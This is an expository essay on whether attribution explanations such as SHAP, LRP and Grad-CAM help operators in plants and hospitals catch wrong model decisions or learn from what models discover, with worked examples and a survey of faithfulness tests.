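# Using explanations to catch wrong machine decisions and to learn from what models discover in safety systems

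## What attributions are and how they are used in safety systems

Hospitals, power plants, factories and air traffic control centres increasingly use trained models to advise human operators. Suppose a model reads a few hundred sensors in a power plant and reports a probable coolant leak. The operator on shift can accept the diagnosis, override it or escalate it to a colleague. The screen also lists the sensors behind the diagnosis, each with an attribution, which is a score for how much that sensor's reading contributed to the output. Researchers have built an interface of roughly this kind for nuclear plants. A model's inputs can also be the pixels of a scan or the words of a report. Attributions are among the most common explanations of model outputs, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An explanation is anything a system shows a person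 as the reason for an output, so similar past cases and written rationales also count.

Advocates claim two benefits for showing operators these scores. The first is that operators can catch wrong decisions. If the leak diagnosis rests mainly on a thermometer that failed last week, the operator has good reason to reject it. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) describes the general benefit as a chance for a competent user to notice inconsistencies between the model's picture of things and their own.

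Engineers can also learn from explanations. If the model keeps giving weight to a pump vibration that no engineer had connected with leaks, and its diagnoses keep turning out right, the engineers may have found machine-discovered knowledge, a true and useful regularity that the model has learned and experts did not know before. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a factory example in which explanations of maintenance models reveal the conditions that lead to equipment failure, and staff act before the machine breaks.

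### Computing the scores

The best-known recipe comes from game theory. Shapley's formula of 1953 divides a team's winnings among its members. Let the members join one at a time and let each demand whatever their arrival adds, which is how *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) interprets it. What a member adds depends on who is already there, so the formula averages over all orders of arrival. For a model, the inputs are the members and the output is the winnings. The score of input $i$ is

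$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A model with two sensors might give a fault probability of 0.1 when neither sensor is abnormal, 0.4 when only the first is, 0.2 when only the second is and 0.9 when both are. Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley formula reduces to a plain average of each input's contributions in those orders. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives the formula for this case.

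| Order of arrival | First sensor adds | Second sensor adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Second, then first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When both sensors read abnormal, the operator sees scores of 0.5 and 0.3. These sum to 0.8, the rise from the baseline of 0.1 to the output of 0.9.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) groups six existing attribution methods into one family and calls its Shapley-based version SHAP. It proves that only the Shapley scores have three properties at once: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Someone still has to decide what the output "without" a sensor means, because the proof doesn't determine it. In the example above,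 an absent sensor reads normal. SHAP instead averages the output over the values that the absent sensors might have had, and the usual shortcut in the calculation is to treat the sensors as independent. Readings from two thermometers on the same pipe are closely related, so with this shortcut the average includes pairs of readings that the plant would never produce.

Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Forty sensors give about a trillion subsets. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) points out that the scores can be computed efficiently for some models, including ensembles of decision trees. For other models, Lundberg and Lee estimate the scores from a sample of subsets.

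Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids subsets altogether and works backwards through a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a stock of relevance and pass it back layer by layer, with each unit receiving a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

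Here $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_i$ is the activity of a unit $i$ that feeds it, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. If the output is 0.9 and two units contributed 4 and −1 to it, they receive 1.2 and −0.3. The total stays at 0.9 in every layer down to the pixels, and a negative score marks evidence against the output. However, conserving the total does not determine a unique set of scores. Splitting the 0.9 by the absolute size of the contributions gives 0.72 and 0.18, which also sums correctly but makes the second unit look like evidence for the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar case to show why their method needs further constraints, and they accept that different algorithms can satisfy those constraints with different results. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to tissue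 images, colouring pixels red where they favour a class and blue where they contradict it.

A gradient heat map answers a simpler question: how much would the output change if this pixel changed slightly? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which needs just one backward pass through the network, and plot its size. The trouble is that sensitivity and contribution can come apart. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers partly cover a rooster. The flowers light up in the gradient map, because changing those pixels could uncover more rooster, yet nobody would call flowers evidence of a rooster. When they overwrote patches of 5,040 images with random values, most important patch first, the model's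 score fell faster in the order given by LRP than in the order given by gradients. (Samek and Müller had helped to devise LRP.)

Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but takes them at the last layer of an image network that preserves position. Each "feature map" in that layer records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the result for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas several older pixel-level methods produce nearly identical pictures for both animals. The result has low resolution. In common networks it is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the whole image, so it can direct a radiologist to a part of the lung without showing which feature there mattered. Because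 the method drops negative values, it also doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis.

### What an attribution leaves out

Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 do not show how the two sensors combine. A second model could give fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 in the same four situations. In this model, each sensor adds a fixed amount regardless of the other's reading, and the Shapley scores are again 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the operator then learns that the second sensor is broken and should have read normal. Correcting the reading lowers the first model's output from 0.9 to 0.4, but the second model's only to 0.6. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the second model still indicates a fault, even though the operator saw identical attributions for both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list the independence of contributions among the assumptions behind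 heat maps, without endorsing it.

A high score also does not mean that the measured quantity causes the fault. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) give the example of a spam filter, whose user can ask how the filter tells spam from other mail or what really distinguishes the two. They argue that explanation algorithms help only with questions that reduce to the first, because they re-describe the model in simpler terms. A humidity sensor, for example, may get a high score because leaks make the room damp, but drying the room will not mend the pipe. This hardly matters to an operator who only wants to know whether there is a leak, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who hopes to learn from the model what makes pipes fail.

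Finally, an attribution does not show whether the output is right, because the calculation is the same for right and wrong outputs. If electrical interference pushes both sensors into the abnormal range, the fault probability of 0.9 is wrong, but the attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 still correctly describe where it came from. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, therefore treats the accuracy of explanations and of decisions as separate things to measure. Operators can catch errors only by adding knowledge of their own, such as awareness of the interference.

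### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what influenced the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a second model, trained on explanations written by people, explains the first model's outputs. Its explanations will sound human but may have no connection with how the first model computed its output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it believing that it shows the model's reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the same concern about language models that explain their own answers, and also considers wrong answers with faithful explanations. These are useful to an operator, because a faithful list of the sensors that influenced the model can expose a broken thermometer. But a list of all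 the textbook sensors for a leak will reassure the operator whether or not the model used them.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from the fact that users do better with explanations. For example, a display might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An unfaithful explanation could therefore in principle help an operator catch errors, as long as its appearance varies with the model's accuracy, but it could not teach anyone what the model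 has learned.

Faithfulness can be tested by computer, but there are several tests to choose from. Suppose a plant has two thermometers on one pipe, the model would diagnose a leak from either one alone, and an explanation names only one of them. The model still diagnoses a leak when given only the named thermometer's reading, so the explanation scores well on sufficiency. The model also still diagnoses a leak when only that reading is removed, so the explanation scores badly on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the named inputs weakens the diagnosis. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures, and a third that checks how well the explanation's scores predict the effect of small changes to the input, can each rank the same pair of explanations in the opposite order to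 the others. It concludes that the choice of measure has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. For example, an operator who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on one suspect sensor would want comprehensiveness.

Making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training models to avoid shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail where the model is used. Some methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness, and one made models more robust to the shortcut while lowering the faithfulness score. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, since any explanation simplifies. They ask instead for the degree of faithfulness by task or type of input, which also seems more useful to a plant or a hospital.

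### Reliance, and who reads the explanation

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that only makes operators more likely to accept the output reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses, 90 of them right, and an operator accepts 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the same operator accepts 88 and 8. Correct decisions rise from 86 to 90, but the number of wrong diagnoses accepted doubles. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations help operators, because in a safety system a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

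Companies have a commercial incentive to use explanations to make users more accepting of a system. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of people who work on AI products, distinguishes appropriate trust from enhanced trust. It reports that product teams often worry about users trusting the system too little, and that these teams want explanations to improve adoption.

Unlike operators, developers can run the model on thousands of cases, inspect its internals and retrain it. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, contrast explanations for model builders with explanations for lay users such as bank customers and patients, and argue that the field has neglected the builders. They want new methods for spotting bugs in faulty models and for extracting knowledge from good ones, the two benefits discussed here, and they would give both jobs to people with technical training. They note that even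 SHAP can be very hard to understand without such training. Operators fit neither group well, because they know the plant or the patient but are usually not experts on models, and they look at one case with limited time. Still, only the operator can catch some errors, such as those caused by a thermometer that failed last week without the developers knowing. Legal duties of human oversight also concern the system in use.

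### Where the two claims come from

Claims that explanations can expose wrong decisions and help people learn from models are about as old as the heat maps. In 2015, Bach and colleagues wrote that a human expert could use their heat maps to verify a classification and to focus further analysis on regions of potential interest. Two years later, Samek and colleagues presented these uses as separate arguments, "verification of the system" and "learning from the system". For verification, they cite a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia, a pattern that came from the closer medical supervision these patients received. A doctor who saw this pattern would recognise the mistake at once. For learning, they argue that models train on millions of examples and may pick up patterns that no person could. They point to move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo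 and Lee Sedol, which a Go expert called "not a human move". This example only partly supports the claim, because players could study the move but had no explanation of it from AlphaGo.

A survey by Adadi and Berrada (2018), *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, gave the field its standard list of motives for explanation: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) summarizes control as identifying and correcting mistakes, and discovery as gaining new insights from the strategies a model has learned. It also cautions that the benefits still need proof in practice. When *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) sorted its participants' reasons into the four categories, most fell under justification, so neither control nor discovery seems to be the main motive among practitioners.

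Selvaraju and colleagues proposed that the purpose of an explanation should depend on how the model compares with people. When the model is weaker, explanations should expose its failures; when the two are level, they should establish appropriate trust; and when the model is much stronger, as in chess or Go, they should teach people. In a control room, the same model can fall into more than one of these categories. A model trained on thousands of routine faults and a handful of rare ones may well beat the operator on the routine faults and lose on the rare ones, with the same list of sensors on the screen each time.

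## What a conflict between an explanation and human knowledge can mean

An operator who finds an unfamiliar sensor at the top of that list can take it as a sign that the diagnosis is wrong, or as a sign that the model has picked up something about the plant that nobody had noticed. Using explanations to catch errors means taking it the first way, and that works only if four premises hold:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the listed sensors really influenced the diagnosis.
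2. Wrong diagnoses tend to have odd-looking reasons, and right ones ordinary reasons.
3. The operator knows enough about the plant to notice that a reason is odd.
4. The operator reads the explanation and acts on it.

### Objections to the premises

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model's mechanism need not match what experts already know. Developers who choose an explanation method because its output agrees with expert opinion may therefore choose one that hides the oddities an operator needs to see. However, an explanation that looks unreasonable may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method, according to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025).

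*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person check the answer. If a model reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path, anyone can trace it in seconds, however the model found it. A valid path confirms the answer, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. Scores for sensors rarely allow this kind of check, because they describe how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed a check, people and model together beat both people alone and the model alone. In 21 of the others they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they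 sorted the tasks, so this supports their theory less than a successful prediction would.

They also object to the idea that wrong decisions look odd, for two reasons. First, a model can be wrong for a sensible reason. In their example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme at length and then calls the film terrible, so a model's explanation for rating the review as positive can include plenty of real praise. Second, a model can be right for a strange reason, and the operator may then reject a correct answer. Even an operator who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

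*Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) describes a system that used a graph of the situation to answer questions about how new information affects a conclusion. The graph was entirely correct for 42% of the wrong answers and contained at least one mistake for 18% of the right ones. Flawed graphs did go with wrong answers, but far from reliably. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that people judge the steps of an explanation by how well these fit what they already believe, whether or not the model is correct, so readers are not much of a safeguard either. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites work on language models that describes "adversarial helpfulness", in which an explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

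The argument depends on the third premise, about what the operator knows, more than it seems to. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that an explanation computed from the model alone cannot help a person who has already seen the model's output judge whether it is right, unless that person knows something about the task. The proof assumes that the output is already the best answer the model can give. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but not whether it should.

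According to Chen and colleagues, it helps to know whether an input is relevant and whether it affects the answer in the way the model assumes. An engineer might know that the canteen thermometer has nothing to do with coolant, or that pressure falls in a leak. But people who already know the right answer can spot a wrong output without an explanation. Explanations can therefore help only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the operator knows too little to judge the diagnosis directly but enough to judge the reasons for it. For example, an operator who knows that a thermometer failed last week can question a diagnosis based on its readings.

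Finally, the operator has to look at the explanation to notice a conflict. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* and found that doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward looked at explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe. Fok and Weld add that people who do notice a mismatch often find it easier to explain it away. A commenter on a blog post by the researcher Jessica Hullman, who said they had written a thesis on decision support in acute care, had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. That is only one person's experience, but it fits the eye-tracking result.

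### Machine knowledge, human knowledge and mistakes on both sides

The case for learning from models starts from the same mismatch. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe it with two overlapping sets, M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. M ∩ H is shared knowledge, H − M is knowledge only people have, and M − H is knowledge only the machine has. AlphaGo's move 37 is the standard example of M − H. Schut and colleagues include both new facts and new ways of reasoning with old facts in M − H, but they exclude superiority that comes from raw computing power. They criticize most research on explaining models for trying to fit M into M ∩ H. Attributions have this problem because they can score only the inputs that somebody chose to measure. If a model has found a new way of combining familiar sensors, the operator sees a list of those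 sensors but not how the model combines them.

Schut and colleagues chose chess for their own test, in which grandmasters studied moves by the program AlphaZero, partly because it is much easier to establish who is right in chess than in science or medicine. In a hospital or a power plant, mistakes on either side can go unnoticed for years. The sets have no place for these, because nobody can know something false. Adding them gives four possibilities for any input that influences the model's output:

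| | Experts also rely on it | Experts do not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It does indicate a fault** | Shared knowledge (M ∩ H): looks ordinary and is sound | Machine-discovered knowledge (M − H): looks odd and is sound |
| **It does not indicate a fault** | Shared mistake: looks ordinary and is unsound | Shortcut: looks odd and is unsound |

Explanations conflict with human knowledge only in the right-hand column, which contains both discoveries and shortcuts. A mistake that the model shares with people causes no conflict, so the explanation reassures the operator when it shouldn't. This can easily happen when experts label the training data, because the model learns their errors along with their knowledge. An explanation can also conflict with human knowledge by omitting a sensor that every engineer considers essential. In that case, the model may have failed to learn something true,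 or the engineers may be wrong about the sensor.

The table assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model. Without that assumption, a conflict has three possible sources: the model is wrong, the explanation misrepresents the model, or human knowledge is incomplete or false. The attribution alone can't show which. If pump vibration gets the highest score for a leak diagnosis, for example, the model may have learned a coincidence, because the pump happened to be worn in the months when most of the leaks in the training data occurred. Or the model may rely mainly on a pressure reading that rises and falls with the vibration, and the attribution method gave vibration too high a score. It is also possible that leaks really do make the pump vibrate early on. Rerunning the model without the vibration reading would help to show whether the score was too high. To find out whether vibration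 is a real warning sign, engineers would need records of leaks from other periods or other pumps, so an operator couldn't settle the question in the minutes after an alarm.

Chen and colleagues use the same word as an example of both an error and a discovery. A model that detects fake hotel reviews gives weight to the word "Chicago". They first say that people would recognise the word as irrelevant, which hints that the prediction is wrong. A few paragraphs later, they say that people could learn from it. Paid crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews in this dataset about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out details such as the street or the neighbourhood. The importance of Chicago itself is an accident of the dataset, but the lack of detail might well mark invented reviews elsewhere. People cannot tell from the highlighted word alone which of these patterns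 the model has found.

### How much an odd reason reveals

An operator who overrides every diagnosis with an odd-looking reason can discard more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 50 are wrong. The reasons look odd in 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the right ones, so 125 diagnoses look odd, and only 30 of them (24%) are wrong. If the operator gets the answer right whenever the model was wrong, overriding all 125 corrects 30 errors and discards 95 correct diagnoses. Overriding is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as much harm as a discarded correct diagnosis. The other 20 errors are missed because their reasons look ordinary.

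In general, let $p$ be the share of diagnoses that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong ones with odd-looking reasons, and $r$ the share of right ones with odd-looking reasons. Overriding every odd-looking diagnosis pays when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed error}}{\text{cost of a discarded correct diagnosis}} > \frac{(1-p)\,r}{p\,s}$$

| Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 | Odd reasons among wrong / right ones | Odd-looking diagnoses | Share of these that are wrong | Cost ratio needed |
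|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% / 10% | 125 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 60% / 10% | 105 | 6% | 16.5 |
| 50 | 58% / 18% | 200 | 15% | 5.9 |

The percentages in the last row come from the flawed graphs in *Think about it!*, though a mistake in a graph is not quite the same as a reason that looks odd to an operator. The explanations are as good in the second row as in the first. Only the model is better, which makes an odd reason a much weaker sign of error.

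The consequences depend on what the operator does next. Dismissing a correct leak diagnosis means missing a leak, which could hardly be more serious, while sending a colleague to look at the pipe takes only a few minutes. With an accurate check, the operator in the first row could catch the same 30 errors without discarding any of the 95 correct diagnoses, but this would take 125 checks. An odd explanation is therefore a much better reason to check a diagnosis than to override it.

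### Advisers that are better than the experts

The second look can be hard in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. Developers want AI advisers to improve on current care, so the advice must sometimes differ from what the clinical team would have done. Festor and colleagues call the result the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which following the advice leads to better outcomes on average, but some of it is worse than what the doctors would have chosen, and they may not have the context to tell which.

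Festor and colleagues conclude that clinicians must think critically and separate new but superior advice from harmful advice. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because clinicians would have to judge the advice by the standards it is meant to improve on. The study had no other standard to use either, so it defined unsafe advice as extreme over- or underdosing that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and a panel of intensive-care specialists confirmed the scenarios. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is open to dispute, since an extreme dose might be right for some patients.

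When a model is more accurate than an expert on the same yes-or-no cases, it is right in most of their disagreements. Suppose the expert gets 80 of 100 cases right, the model gets 90 right, and they disagree on 20. The model must then be right in 15 of the disagreements and the expert in 5. An expert who always overrides the model gets 80 right, and one who never does gets 90. To beat 90, the expert's overrides must correct more errors than they introduce. Explanations would have to help the expert tell the 5 cases from the 15, even though the model's answer looks wrong to the expert in all 20.

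This also affects how to judge operators afterwards, because the usual definition of over-reliance depends on the outcome. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person who accepts the model's answer is acting sensibly, yet in the rare case where the answer is wrong, this counts as over-reliance. They would rather ask whether the person deferred when the model could be expected to do better. Hullman objects to the usual definition on similar grounds, because it confuses misjudging the odds with acting badly on them. Outcomes are still worth counting, since a missed leak harms the plant either way, but they don't prove that the operator made a bad decision.

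### From explaining a model to understanding the world

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes the proximate and ultimate aims of explaining a model. The proximate aim is always to make some aspect of the model clear to somebody. The ultimate aim in medical practice is to bring reliable methods into use with patients' consent, or simply to save lives, whereas in science it is to understand the phenomenon being studied. So when an explanation shows that a model relied on a strange cue, a doctor needs to know whether to follow the model's advice, and a researcher needs to know why the cue works.

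Boge describes three ways a successful model could help researchers. They can study how the model makes its predictions and adopt its approach, for example after finding that it relies on a feature nobody had thought relevant. They can also build a second model that reproduces the predictions in terms people understand. Physicists have tried this by comparing a network's decisions with those based on known physical variables, although mostly on well-understood benchmark data. Finally, researchers can learn from the predictions themselves, without an explanation.

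Researchers disagree about how much people can learn in that last way. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that an unexplained model can at best give people a better grasp of a subject as a whole, without explaining why anything happens. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) supports the reply with the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acids. Biologists have learned a great deal from it about which structures exist, but it gives no mechanism for how proteins fold. Sullivan's point still matters for conflicts in a control room, because establishing that pump vibration indicates leaks takes evidence about pumps, however much detail people have about the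 model.

Boge and Mosig want researchers to treat what they learn from explanations like any other scientific explanation and make it testable. They describe particle physics work in which researchers added certain physical quantities to a network's training data and saw hardly any improvement. When researchers removed the information about these quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently learned to derive these quantities from the original data, although neither test showed how.

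The history of scurvy shows what can go wrong when people have a reliable regularity but no explanation for it. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. The remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after vitamin C was identified in 1933. A regularity taken from a model could fail in the same way if somebody changes a condition that nobody knew was important.

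Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a simplified stand-in for an opaque model can produce understanding even if it is not strictly faithful, just as scientists understand the world through idealisations that are literally false. This argument is more convincing for a developer who wants a general picture of a model than for an operator with one case to decide. Some of the philosophers Páez cites still require the central claims to be true, and an attribution that ranks the wrong sensor first would not meet that requirement. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that unfaithful but plausible explanations could spread false knowledge among users.

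### When an explanation carries information

The machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg doubts that even carefully computed explanations are reliable enough for the ways people use them. In her talk *Theoretical guarantees for explainable AI?* she argued that explanations can increase trust in a system only if they are trustworthy, and that strong guarantees might be hard to obtain in the interesting cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, including von Luxburg, 2025) supports part of this doubt with theorems about tabular data, such as sensor readings.

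Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the plant's system might contain, as far as the operator knows, and let $f$ be the actual one. Tonight's readings are $x_0$, and $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ is the explanation. Seeing the output narrows the possibilities to the first set below, and seeing the explanation narrows them to the second:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

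$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if, for other sets of readings drawn at random, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs that the output alone left open. This is a weak requirement, but gradients fail it when the operator knows only that the model is differentiable. One can change any model with the right output in a tiny region around tonight's readings so that its gradient matches the explanation. Its outputs on the other readings stay the same, so the gradient rules nothing out.

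SHAP scores depend on more of the model, namely its average output and its outputs for readings that share at least one value with tonight's. But a decision tree of unlimited depth can produce any outputs for other readings, within regions so small that the scores don't change. The result holds even for models that only add up one contribution per sensor, if each contribution can jump without limit, although SHAP recovers those contributions exactly. Collecting explanations for any finite number of cases doesn't help. The two-sensor models described earlier, which had identical scores but responded differently to a corrected reading, are a small example of the same problem.

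Explanations become informative when the operator knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees have limited depth or that its gradient changes slowly. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend accompanying each explanation with information about the model's complexity or stability. A paper from the same circle of researchers, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), compares explanations to statistics such as the mean or the median, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. Hullman, who heard von Luxburg's talk, concluded that the guarantees cover simple models, which hardly need explaining, and offer little for the large networks that do.

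Günther and colleagues still think that explanations can serve as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned about high-risk uses. Their standard is also strict, because they consider only what an explanation rules out with certainty and leave arguments from probability to later work. If a plant's model changes smoothly, its attributions may be a decent guide to its behaviour even though nobody has proved it.

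Another reply is that the provider's motives matter. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of explanations in cases such as a bank that has to explain a refused loan and can choose whichever explanation suits it. They consider medical decision support largely cooperative, since developers and doctors both want a good system. A summary on the blog Machine Learning for Science (2022) says that explanations may offer useful insights in cooperative settings. Good intentions remove the risk of manipulation, but the later theorems apply even to an honest provider who computes the scores perfectly.

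One could also defend explanations purely by their results, arguing that if operators decide better with them, it hardly matters what the scores mean. Hullman calls this defence shaky footing for a research programme. Scores defended this way could at most help operators catch errors, like the highlighted punctuation marks in the earlier example.

A comment under her post relays a suggestion that hospitals test a model's advice in clinical trials instead of trying to explain it. Bordt and colleagues also favour testing decisions directly in many cases. If the system allows it, the operator with the broken thermometer can do a similar test on a small scale by replacing the bad reading with a plausible one and rerunning the model. The attribution gives the operator a reason to try this, and the new output shows whether the diagnosis depended on the thermometer.

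## Tests of whether explanations reveal planted faults

An operator who replaces one suspect reading and reruns the model gets an answer about one case. Researchers do the same on thousands of inputs to score attribution methods. In the deletion test, they replace the input with the highest attribution, then the top two, then the top three, and record the model's output each time. *Sparks of Explainability* writes step $k$ as

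$$\text{Deletion}^{(k)} = f\bigl(x_{[x_i = x_0,\; i \in u]}\bigr)$$

where $u$ contains the $k$ inputs with the highest scores and $x_0$ is a neutral replacement value, the baseline. If the top-ranked inputs really mattered, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an input made up entirely of baseline values and adds the real ones back, most important first, so there a large area is better.

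Tests of faithfulness check whether an explanation accurately reflects how a model makes decisions, which doesn't require a planted fault. A faithful explanation of a bad model passes as easily as one of a good model. To test whether explanations expose faults, researchers have to build a faulty model on purpose and check whether the explanation reveals the fault.

### The choice of replacement value

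Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for linear models, the best explanation method depends on the baseline, meaning the altered values that a test substitutes for the original readings. Suppose a model adds reading B to five times reading A, with A at 1 and B at 8. Setting B to zero lowers the output by 8, while setting A to zero lowers it by 5, so this test favours methods that estimate each reading's contribution and therefore rank B first. If the test instead adds the same random amount to each reading, A moves the output five times as far as B, which favours plain gradients because they rank A first.

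They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking again changed with the baseline. The insertion ranking was steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. None of the usual baselines both removed the information and left a reasonably normal image. The same problem would arise in a plant, where a pressure of zero may never occur during operation. If the leak probability drops when a tester sets the pressure to zero, the model may just be reacting to an impossible reading.

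A high score can also mislead when someone has optimised for it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes attribution maps tuned directly to the insertion test. Their scores stayed high even after the researchers disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction. Deletion and insertion tests are still common, though. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks methods by the difference between the two areas, and repeats the evaluation with a second kind of replacement because the results are known to be sensitive to that choice. Repeating the evaluation seems like a minimum, given that the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that different removal tests often rank the same methods differently.

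### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a more basic test of whether a heat map depends on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what a network has learned, so its heat maps should change.

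Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that drops negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. People could still make out the shape of a bird in its maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals.

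In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Yet the guided-backpropagation map for a handwritten zero looked sensible, marking most of the digit as positive evidence.

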